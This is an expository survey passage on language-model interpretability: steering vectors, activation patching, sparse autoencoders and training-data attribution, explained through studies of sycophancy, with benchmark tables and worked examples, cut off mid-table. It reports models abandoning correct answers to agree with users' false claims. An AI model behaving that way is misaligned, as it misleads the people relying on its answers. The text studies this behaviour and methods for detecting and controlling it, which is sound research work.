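# Steering, circuit tracing and training-data attribution as explanations of language model behaviour

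## Three ways to explain a model's behaviour

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, and the procedure sets billions of numerical weights. Because nobody writes the model's rules by hand, developers cannot trace unwelcome behaviour to a line of code.

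Three families of methods are meant to fill that gap. Steering involves changing the model's internal state while it runs and observing the output. Circuit tracing follows the computation that led to an answer. Training-data attribution looks for the training examples that influenced the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats all three as ways to understand a model's mechanisms, but warns that even a correct account of a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

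### One wrong answer, three questions

Suppose a four-choice science question has the correct answer (D), helium. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, picks (D). The user then adds a sentence saying they believe the answer is (B), hydrogen, and the model picks (B). Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied this switch in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly by itself but got wrong once the user stated a false opinion. They also shuffled the letters and answer texts, and removed any question on which the model kept picking the same letter after the correct answer had moved to a different one.

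The general name for this is sycophancy, which covers several behaviours that may have little in common inside the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), for instance, separates factual sycophancy, where a model stops correcting a false claim and endorses it, from opinion sycophancy, where it abandons a neutral stance to share the user's view. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a plain statement of opinion was enough to induce factual sycophancy in all seven models tested, and that the user's claimed expertise made no significant difference.

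One way to explain why the model said hydrogen is to find the internal state that drove the answer. The model's internal activations differ between the run with the opinion and the run without it, and part of that difference presumably changes the answer. Steering tests a candidate directly by adding the suspected pattern to a run and checking whether agreement increases.

One can also ask which steps of computation produced the answer, since different computations can end in the same word. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes two possible reasons a model might agree that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model may have learned to please without distinguishing true claims from false ones, or the circuitry that responds to false statements may respond to this one too, but later components produce agreement regardless. The paper finds the second pattern in twelve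 open-weight models. When this happens, the model already contains a signal that a monitor could read.

The third way is to identify which training examples taught the model the behaviour. Human preference data is usually suspected of teaching sycophancy, because people like being agreed with. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked three preference datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was the right response. If preference data teaches sycophancy, it does so through only some of its examples.

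### From prompt to answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer contains attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of many heads working in parallel, each of which brings a weighted mixture of content from the tokens so far to the current one. The MLP works on each token separately. It expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size.

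Neither of them overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and this running vector, one for each token, is the residual stream. If h₀ is the token's starting vector, then after layer ℓ, leaving aside some rescaling,

h_ℓ = h₀ + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer ℓ)

The value of such a vector at one layer for one token is called an activation. Much of interpretability relies on the vector being a sum of contributions. This lets an experimenter steer the model by adding a vector of their own, or isolate one attention head's contribution and replace only that.

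After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into logits, one raw score for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. Only a few logits matter for the helium question, and the logit of (D) minus the logit of (B) is a convenient measure of how far the user's opinion has shifted the answer.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on a training example. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the loss is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and training uses it to move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After pretraining, most assistants go through supervised fine-tuning on example instructions and responses, then preference training on pairs of a chosen and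 a rejected response. Each example affects the model only through small changes to weights that every other example also changes. This makes attribution hard, so much of it relies on influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how the model would differ if an example had been left out.

### Directions, neurons and dictionaries

Single neurons, the units in the hidden part of an MLP, are an obvious but unreliable place to look for a concept such as "the user thinks it is B". Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many others respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated, so any label for such a neuron is either wrong or too long to be useful.

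Researchers therefore look for directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction φ in the space of activations. The dot product φ·h then measures how strongly the concept is present in activation h, and adding a multiple of φ to h shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. The word "feature" often means such a direction. The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation for why neurons mix meanings. It holds that models encode more features than their activations have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but when d is large it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If a model represents its features with such directions, each neuron's activation depends on many of them.

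Barez and colleagues treat both ideas as hypotheses that hold in some settings and fail in others. Some representations do not lie along a single line. A neuron can also carry several meanings even when the network has enough neurons to give each meaning its own, so such neurons do not prove superposition. Even if one direction controls a behaviour, the model may represent the same thing elsewhere in another form.

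A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the whole set of directions without anyone naming them in advance. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, and the decoder rebuilds h as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by z. Training minimises

‖h − decoder(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over activations from a large body of text. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, with λ setting how heavily, so that only a few of the thousands available come on at once.

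The result is a dictionary of numbered directions. A person or another model names each feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most and writing a description. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) relied on such descriptions when it searched Neuronpedia, a public database of features, for the word "sycophantic" and took the 50 best matches for each model. This is a sensible way to start, but the description only records which text activates a feature, and a feature can activate reliably around flattery without helping to produce it.

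### What an investigator needs

Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot do any of this. Steering requires the weights, or at least a way to read and change activations during a run. It also requires prompts that bring out the behaviour and matching prompts that do not. The computing requirements can be modest. Chen and colleagues ran each of their analyses on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, and no job took more than four hours.

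Tracing a circuit through attention heads and MLPs requires the same access. Tracing it through features, as attribution graphs do for a single answer, also requires a dictionary trained for that model. Researchers have published dictionaries for a few open models, including Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B. For most other models, someone has to train one first.

Of the three methods, training-data attribution requires the most access. It needs the training corpus, and often the training recipe and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy through three model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, because their developers publish these materials. Even these releases were incomplete. Tülu 3 starts from a Llama base model whose pretraining corpus is not public. The reinforcement-learning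 stages come with prompts and rewards but no responses, so there was nothing to score. Other models, whose own preference training outsiders cannot inspect, wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Access determines which experiments are possible, but the claims an experiment can support are a separate matter. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies those claims using a three-level ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level is association, which concerns whether A and B go together. The next is intervention, which concerns whether changing A changes B. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. The paper uses a model's refusals as its example, but the helium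 question works equally well.

**Association.** Researchers collect activations from runs where the model gave in to the user and runs where it did not, then train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell them apart. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports 100% accuracy from the residual stream, on data like that used to train the probe, and 93–100% from SAE features. Such a result shows that sycophancy can be decoded from those activations, but not that the model uses the information the probe detects.

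The probe may merely be picking up wording. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) checked this by training classifiers on the text alone. For a reasoning model based on Llama-8B, the activation probe outperformed the text classifiers by 15.2%. For the Qwen models, text did as well as activations at low thresholds, and the probe did better only where the lean towards the user was strong. This is a good control, but even when a probe passes it, the evidence remains associational, because activations can hold information that nothing later in the network uses. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which researchers removed the information that probes had used to identify parts of speech in BERT, an older language model, and the model predicted words almost as well as before.

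**Intervention.** Chen and colleagues went a level higher with activation patching. They took the residual stream at the last token from the plain run, where the model answers helium, and copied it into the run with the user's opinion, one layer at a time. Writing Δ for the logit of (D) minus the logit of (B), they scored each layer by

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. Patching a late layer will restore the old answer whatever caused the change, so they added a control. This was a third prompt with no opinion in it, which swaps the answer letters for helium and hydrogen so that (B) becomes correct.

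Patching into this control had almost no effect before layer 17 and a sharp effect after that. Patching into the opinion run began to restore the answer around layer 12, so the user's opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. Patching heads one by one pointed to a small group of early heads. When the researchers ablated these heads (removed their contribution), most of the sycophantic agreement disappeared and accuracy on plain questions fell only slightly. In the Mistral and Gemma models they tested, the signal was spread over more heads.

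This supports the claim that, in these models and on prompts like these, changing the output of these heads changes how often the model adopts the user's error. It does not make them the mechanism of sycophancy, as Chen and colleagues' own follow-up shows. When the user named no answer and only asked whether the model was sure, the effects of the early heads correlated at just 0.27 with their effects when the user did name one, and only four of the top ten heads were the same. Some of the newly important heads appear to suppress the correct answer. A fix aimed at the first group of heads could well leave much of this second form of sycophancy in place.

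**Counterfactual.** A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as whether the model that answered "hydrogen" in one conversation yesterday would have answered "helium" if those heads had not carried the user's opinion. An average over many prompts cannot answer this, because an ablation that removes most sycophancy still leaves the answers to some prompts unchanged. Answering it fully takes three steps: inferring from the observed run everything else that shaped it, making the change, and computing the new output with everything else held fixed.

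With random sampling switched off, a neural network gives the same output for the same prompt every time, so one can rerun the prompt with an edited activation. That seems to make it easy to find out what would have happened under a fully specified edit. Joshi and colleagues nonetheless place ordinary patching on the second level, because it carries out the middle step without a model of what should stay fixed. Their point is strongest when the claim is about a concept rather than a vector. "If the heads had not carried the opinion" could mean setting their output to zero, to its average, or to its value in the plain run, and the three edits may give different answers. A careful claim therefore specifies the edit and the prompt, and does not extend to other conversations.

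The ladder applies to training data too. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each training dataset activates a sycophancy direction, and in all three families the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. These scores show association, and Yang and colleagues say they don't settle causation. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) intervened by retraining. OLMo-3-7B gave in to pushback on 35% of questions when trained on the original preference pairs, and on 0.6% when the chosen and rejected responses were reversed.

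That preference data therefore matters a great deal in this setting, but this doesn't mean anyone can identify the examples responsible. Blank and colleagues scored all 260,000 pairs for their likely contribution and removed up to 60,000 of the highest-scoring ones, with little effect. The counterfactual question here is whether a given answer would have changed without a given pair. When the signal is spread across so many pairs, removing almost any single one may hardly change the answer.

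### Saying exactly what was measured

In causal inference, an estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. Identifying each study's estimand helps when two careful studies seem to contradict each other. For example, Blank and colleagues find that sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B rises from 12% to 32% during preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, and on their closest benchmark the rate rises only from 60.5% to 63.8% during the same stage of the same model's training.

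The two teams measured different things. Blank and colleagues took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model had first answered correctly and measured how often it switched to a wrong answer after a short challenge such as "Are you sure?", averaged over eleven challenges. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions with four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last backed by a citation. Their other two benchmarks concern agreement with a user's opinions and emotional validation of users who ask for advice. A model can already give in to an elaborate rebuttal before preference training and learn to give in to a bare one during it. Both teams found that the official Tülu 3 checkpoints switched less after preference training than before. It remains unclear which difference in set-up accounts for the gap on OLMo.

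Identifiability means that the evidence is enough to determine the estimand. Hypotheses that fit the results of a set of experiments equally well form an equivalence class. The estimand is identifiable if all hypotheses in the same class give it the same value and hypotheses in different classes give it different values. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up won't show which one is magnetised, but testing them with a magnet will.

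The heads in the helium example posed the same kind of problem. When the user names (B) and the model answers (B), heads that carry the user's opinion and heads that merely copy a letter would produce identical results. Chen and colleagues told the two apart by having the user refer to hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element, without using any word from the answer. Eight of the top ten heads stayed the same, which is strong evidence against copying. It is harder to rule out, with these prompts alone, that the heads mark whatever option the prompt singles out, whether or not the user endorses it.

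This difficulty is inherent in sparse autoencoders, because many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Preferring dictionaries with few active features narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. When someone reports having found "the sycophancy feature", it is therefore doubtful that it is the only one.

In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues had a language model compare the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them. Of the 185 that could be scored, 53.5% could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, or 47% when conventional phrases were treated more leniently. Other language models repeated the ratings with only moderate agreement, and Joshi and colleagues caution that the figure describes the field's vocabulary and does not show that its findings are unreliable. The overstated claims were typically one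 level too strong, as when a paper described a patching result as the discovery of "the circuit". About one claim in eight was two levels too strong, usually because the paper used a successful probe as evidence that the model "encodes" a concept.

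## Building and applying a steering vector

A probe that separates sycophantic runs from honest ones provides a direction in activation space, and steering can test whether that direction affects the output. Most current steering methods derive from contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They applied it to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models and to seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (accepting correction or modification by people).

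### From pairs of texts to a vector

Building a steering vector starts with pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. Panickssery and colleagues took two-option questions and wrote each one twice, once ending in the letter of the sycophantic answer and once in the other letter, so the two texts differ by a single token. The letters A and B produce different activations whatever they stand for, so the vector will partly encode the letter unless the sycophantic answer is A about as often as B.

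The investigator then runs the model on both texts, stores the residual stream at layer ℓ at the answer letter, subtracts one from the other and averages over all N pairs:

v_ℓ = (1/N) Σ [h_ℓ(question, positive answer) − h_ℓ(question, negative answer)]

To steer, the investigator adds this vector at the same layer during a new run:

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + αv_ℓ

Here α is the dose. A positive dose should produce more of the behaviour and a negative dose less.

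Suppose, in a simplified example with three-dimensional activations, that two questions give the positive activations (2, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) and the negative activations (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Subtracting the negative activation from the positive one in each pair gives (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, −2), and their mean is (2, 0, −1). The second coordinate is zero because it varied between the questions but not within either pair.

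Suppose a new prompt has activation (1, 1, 1), and a later part of the model computes a readout of the behaviour as the dot product of the activation with the weights (1, 0, 0.5). Without steering, the readout is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Adding the vector at a dose of 1 changes the activation to (3, 1, 0) and the readout to 3.0. The increase of 1.5 is the dot product of the vector with the weights, so doubling the dose would double the increase. Real models follow this linear rule only roughly, and they deviate from it more as the dose grows.

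### Layer, tokens and dose

Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by testing every layer with doses of −1 and 1 and keeping the one with the largest effect on 50 held-out questions. The best layer was 13 in the smaller model and usually 14 or 15 in the larger one. A vector taken from layer 13 also worked at neighbouring layers, but its effect fell steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the relevant information by then.

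These numbers do not transfer reliably to other behaviours. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, found that the best layer varies a lot from concept to concept. A study that uses the same layer for every concept can therefore report that a concept is hard to steer when the problem was the choice of layer.

CAA adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, which limits how large the vector can be before the text deteriorates. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that using fewer, well-chosen positions might allow a better trade-off between steering strength and text quality.

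Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of dose in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generating 1.4 million steered responses from three small models across 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A language model labelled each response under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if it no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. As the dose rose, under-steering became less common and over-steering more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. Some concepts had a wide range of useful doses, while for others the output went almost directly from unaffected to incoherent. Across all doses, between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector.

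A dose is also meaningful only within its own set-up. On two of the three models, vectors taken from probes needed roughly twenty times the dose of mean-difference vectors to have a comparable effect. It is sensible to sweep layer and dose together and to fix the selection rule beforehand. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, for example, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) chose the setting with the highest score for the desired trait among those that kept at least 90% of the unsteered model's coherence.

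### Measuring the effect and the damage

In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer in both directions, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 when added and 0.56 when subtracted. But in free-form answers from the smaller model, adding a sycophancy vector raised GPT-4's rating of sycophancy from 0.58 to 1.26 on a ten-point scale, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 0.26. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it is a good reason to test a vector on free text as well as on multiple-choice questions.

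The damage has to be measured separately. Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, reduced to two options per question. The unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. They concluded that steering does not significantly affect performance, but guessing would score 0.5, so the worst steered version lost nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

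Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, measured how far steering shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text, which is unrelated to the target behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, recommends three measurements: the target behaviour across a range of doses, the loss of general capability, and the effect on other specific behaviours that should stay the same. The last is the easiest to leave out. A vector that makes a model less sycophantic may also make it curt, and neither MMLU nor a fluency score would reveal that.

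### Removing a direction

Sometimes the question is what the model does without a direction. Subtracting the steering vector does not answer it, because subtraction moves every activation by the same amount however much of the direction it contained. Projection removes exactly the component that is present. With v̂ = v/‖v‖, the vector scaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

In the three-number example, the dot product of (1, 1, 1) with (2, 0, −1) is 1 and the squared length of the vector is 5. Projection therefore subtracts a fifth of the vector and leaves (0.6, 1, 1.2), whose dot product with the vector is zero. The readout falls from 1.5 to 1.2 rather than to 0 because its weights are not exactly parallel to the vector, so removing the direction leaves part of what the later component reads. Subtracting the whole vector would give (−1, 1, 2) and a readout of 0.

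Removal is a special case of setting the projection to a chosen value s:

h′ = h + (s − h·v̂)v̂

Setting s = 0 removes the direction. Herbster and colleagues set s to a value typical of honest responses and applied the correction only to tokens whose projection fell on the dishonest side of a boundary learned by a classifier. A variant reflects those tokens across the boundary, so tokens farther from it move more.

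They tested both methods on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, using system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. The selective methods and plain addition all restored much of the lost honesty and compassion. Plain addition lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks even at its best setting, and it led to more repetition over long conversations. The selective methods mostly avoided these problems, but the version with a fixed target reduced capability on Llama. Ordinary text unrelated to honesty fell near or below that model's honesty boundary, so the method changed many tokens that needed no correction.

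### Where directions come from

An earlier method, activation addition, uses a single pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", instead of averaging over hundreds of pairs. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues described it in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). The method pads the prompts to the same number of tokens, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer, and adds the result at a chosen position in the user's prompt. At the best layer, a "weddings" vector made over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contain wedding-related words, compared with about 2% normally. With the vector, the model also predicted wedding-related sentences better and other sentences about as well as before. The weakness of using a single pair is that the vector also includes every other difference between the two prompts.

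Inference-time intervention, from the same year, works on attention heads. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They then steered only the K best heads:

x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + Σ_k Q_k(a_k + ασ_kθ_k)

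Here a_k is the output of head k, θ_k its "truthful" direction, σ_k the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and Q_k the matrix that writes the head's output into the residual stream. For heads outside the top K, θ_k is zero. Scaling by σ_k lets a single steering strength suit heads whose activations vary by different amounts.

The share of truthful answers from Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. A model can score well on truthfulness by replying "I have no comment" to everything, so Li and colleagues also scored how informative the answers were. They found a tradeoff between truthfulness and helpfulness as steering gets stronger. Another limitation is that each head receives the same direction whatever the input. *IDEEA* (2026) addresses this by matching activations to clusters to choose directions that suit the input.

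The persona vector method, introduced in 2025, generates the pairs automatically. Given a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy, a language model writes five instructions that call for the trait, five that call for its opposite, and a set of questions. The target model answers the questions under each instruction. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) used this pipeline with 20 training questions and ten sampled answers per prompt, which gives 1,000 answers on each side. A judge then discarded answers that were incoherent or failed to follow the instruction. The vector is again a difference in means, now averaged over all response tokens.

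Averaging activations over the model's own freely generated responses brings the vector closer to the conditions in which people will use it. Robertson and colleagues found that these averages steer better than activations from the last token of the prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the same vector can monitor a trait, or suppress one that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

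A sparse autoencoder needs no pairs, because each feature in its dictionary already has a direction d_f. One can add that direction like any other vector, or clamp the feature, which means fixing its strength at a value α. Clamping takes several steps. The investigator encodes the activation, replaces the strength z_f with α, decodes, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct in the first place. Because the decoder is linear, all of this reduces to

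h′ = h + (α − z_f)d_f

So clamping a feature means adding its vector in an amount that depends on how active the feature already was. Choosing the feature is the hard part, and most people rely on its label to do it.

Learned interventions use gradient descent to find a vector that produces the desired output. The most developed version imitates prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same response through a model twice, with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, and subtracted the activations to see what the instruction had changed. The change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas CAA applies the same push everywhere. They therefore let the dose depend on the activation itself:

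h′ = h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·v

Training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered activations match the prompted ones as closely as possible, either at one layer or at all of them. This gives better control, but the results are harder to interpret as evidence about a single direction, particularly when every layer has its own vector.

### AxBench and the reply to it

The papers behind these methods use different models, behaviours and judges, so their results are hard to compare. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested the methods on one benchmark, *AXBENCH*. They sampled 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of SAE features, using two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o-mini wrote responses containing each concept, and each method that learns from examples received 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

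The steering task is to answer an ordinary instruction while working in the concept, for instance the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of the three scores zero overall. Each concept comes with ten instructions. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, picked the one that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

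They also tested detection, meaning how well each method recognises text that contains the concept. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over the four layers, the results were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
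| ReFT-r1, a learned vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked better than every form of steering, and a difference in means beat SAE features at both detection and steering. The last two rows are the most useful for anyone who wants explanations. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting the concept but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features for their ability to detect the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

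The test takes its concepts from the sparse autoencoders' own labels, which should favour the autoencoders if the labels are accurate. But if a label is wrong, the test scores the feature on a concept it does not represent. Wu and colleagues accept that weak labels explain at least part of the result.

Jørgensen and Hansen followed up on this in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). Instead of machine-written labels, they used the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users of eleven Stack Exchange forums give their own posts. For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags and features with little direct influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They then clamped each feature in Gemma-2-9B, choosing a separate dose for each.

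On several forums the features scored roughly 0.6, about the same as the LoRA reference, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported less than 0.2 for SAE features in the same model. Prompting still scored higher. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 randomly chosen features, using the features' published labels, the scores were about as low as those Wu and colleagues had reported, so the improvement comes from the selection and labelling, not from a judge that gives higher scores.

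The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the LoRA figure comes from the 2025 benchmark, whose concepts are often narrow and awkward, while the new labels are popular topics. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, and LoRA might well have done so too. Selection also matters, because AxBench measured how features perform on average over a fixed list of concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen measured how the best-matched features perform. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, strong effects in selected cases are compatible with a low average. It can therefore be true both that many published labels describe poorly what a feature does and that a dictionary contains a fair number of features that do what a well-chosen label would suggest.

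Learned interventions have since overtaken both for control. At layer 20 of the two Gemma models, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that steers at every layer scored 0.871 and 1.120, against 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting, though the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. The method did less well on formatting instructions, where prompting did better on two of the four models they tested. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and see its use in research, where researchers can use a feature's effect to confirm or refute its label.

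### Predicting what will steer

Testing every feature, layer and dose takes a lot of compute, so several groups have looked for ways to predict whether a direction will work before trying it. A dictionary feature's effect depends on which later components use it, so its label, though the most obvious sign, may not predict that effect.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that both seem to mean "green". The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. Both are active when a user asks for the colour of grass, respond to similar text, and directly promote tokens related to green. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The example appears in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic's interpretability team.

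The feature that matters feeds into later features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the other feeds into features for writing hexadecimal colour codes. Goel and colleagues therefore asked the model for the hex value of green, and this time suppressing the second feature changed the answer, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

To test whether the idea generalises, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steers the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to steer it, and scored the steering feature's position as (rank − 1)/(number of candidates − 1), so a perfect ranking scores 0 and random ordering averages 0.5. When Claude saw only the passages that most activate each feature, the score was 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the tokens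 that each feature directly favours gave 0.446, and then adding the downstream features gave 0.355. The sample is small and 0.355 is still far from reliable, but the result suggests that the usual descriptions leave out much of what determines a feature's effect.

The same reasoning applies to any steering vector. In the three-number example, suppose the later component had the weights (1, 0, 2) instead of (1, 0, 0.5). Its readout for (1, 1, 1) would be 3, and adding (2, 0, −1) would leave it at 3. The vector would separate the positive and negative texts as well as before, but adding it would not change this component's readout.

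*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) turns this into a measurement for concepts whose answer is a single token. The method passes each layer's activation straight to the model's output matrix, as if that layer were the last. The layer's score is the share of prompts on which the correct token already ranks first. Across 24 pairs of contrasting answers and five models, a concept's best score correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect that steering achieved. A trained probe did not help predict where steering would work, because it classified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect.

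The score also helps to choose the layer. With a Paris vector applied at layer 22, Gemma-2-2B completes "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the same procedure at layer 13, the middle of the network, has no effect. Billa suggests skipping mean-difference steering if the best score is below 0.05, and expects it to be viable above 0.1. The correlation is high partly because it includes concepts for which both numbers are near zero. Among concepts that score above 0.1, it falls to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models, though it stays above 0.8 on the larger ones. The method so far provides little information about behaviours like sycophancy, which no single token expresses. In Billa's own refusal example, steering works well from the middle layer.

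For broader traits, Robertson and colleagues narrow the search for a layer by measuring how closely the differences from individual pairs agree. At each layer, they take every pair's difference at the last token of the prompt and compute the average cosine similarity between those differences. In the three-number example, the differences (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, −2) have a cosine of 0.71, so they agree fairly well. Steering tends to work at layers with high agreement. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement reduced the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by an average of 39.8%.

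Some concepts are still difficult to steer. Robertson and colleagues found that for these concepts, the pairs often agree within one question but point in different directions from one question to the next, so the average matches none of them well. Concepts with more of this disagreement between questions tended to have lower best steering scores (a correlation of −0.46), but this leaves most of the variation between concepts unexplained.

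Fan and colleagues predict the outcome a little later, after generating six tokens with steering on. They run the same tokens through the model with steering off and compare the activations at several layers. A classifier trained on these comparisons sorts attempts into under-steered, successful and over-steered. For mean-difference vectors, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged about 0.80 over the three outcomes on concepts from its training set and 0.72 on new ones. Finding a good steering strength this way takes much less compute, because a failing attempt can stop after six tokens.

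## Testing what a steering result shows

Suppose adding a sycophancy vector makes a model agree with more false statements, and subtracting it makes the model agree with fewer. This is direct evidence for the control claim, that the vector changes the behaviour. It is only weak evidence for the mechanism claim, that the model uses the concept of sycophancy when it behaves this way without steering, because the evidence comes from runs in which the investigator intervened.

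To test whether steering controls a behaviour, researchers can measure how large the effect is on new prompts, how often it reverses, whether it appears in free text and what else the steering damages. Claiming that the direction is part of the model's own mechanism requires more evidence. The effect should depend on this particular direction and follow the meaning of the answer, and the steered activations should resemble ones the model produces without steering. The most direct test is to remove the direction from unsteered runs by projection and see whether the behaviour weakens. Even this test can miss a real mechanism if the model holds the same information elsewhere.

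### Effects that vary and reverse

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built contrastive vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs for each, and tested every vector on 500 new two-option questions. On average, the vectors raised the target answer's logit relative to the other answer's, but they lowered it on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

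Two properties of the training activations help to predict which behaviours steer reliably. One is directional agreement. Robertson and colleagues measured it between pairs, while Braun takes the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector, where

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here is a small calculation for two sets of three differences:

| Set | Differences | Mean (the steering vector) | Cosines with the mean | Average |
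|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 1, 0.89, 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Incoherent | (2, 0), (1, −2), (−1, 2) | (0.67, 0) | 1, 0.45, −0.45 | 0.33 |

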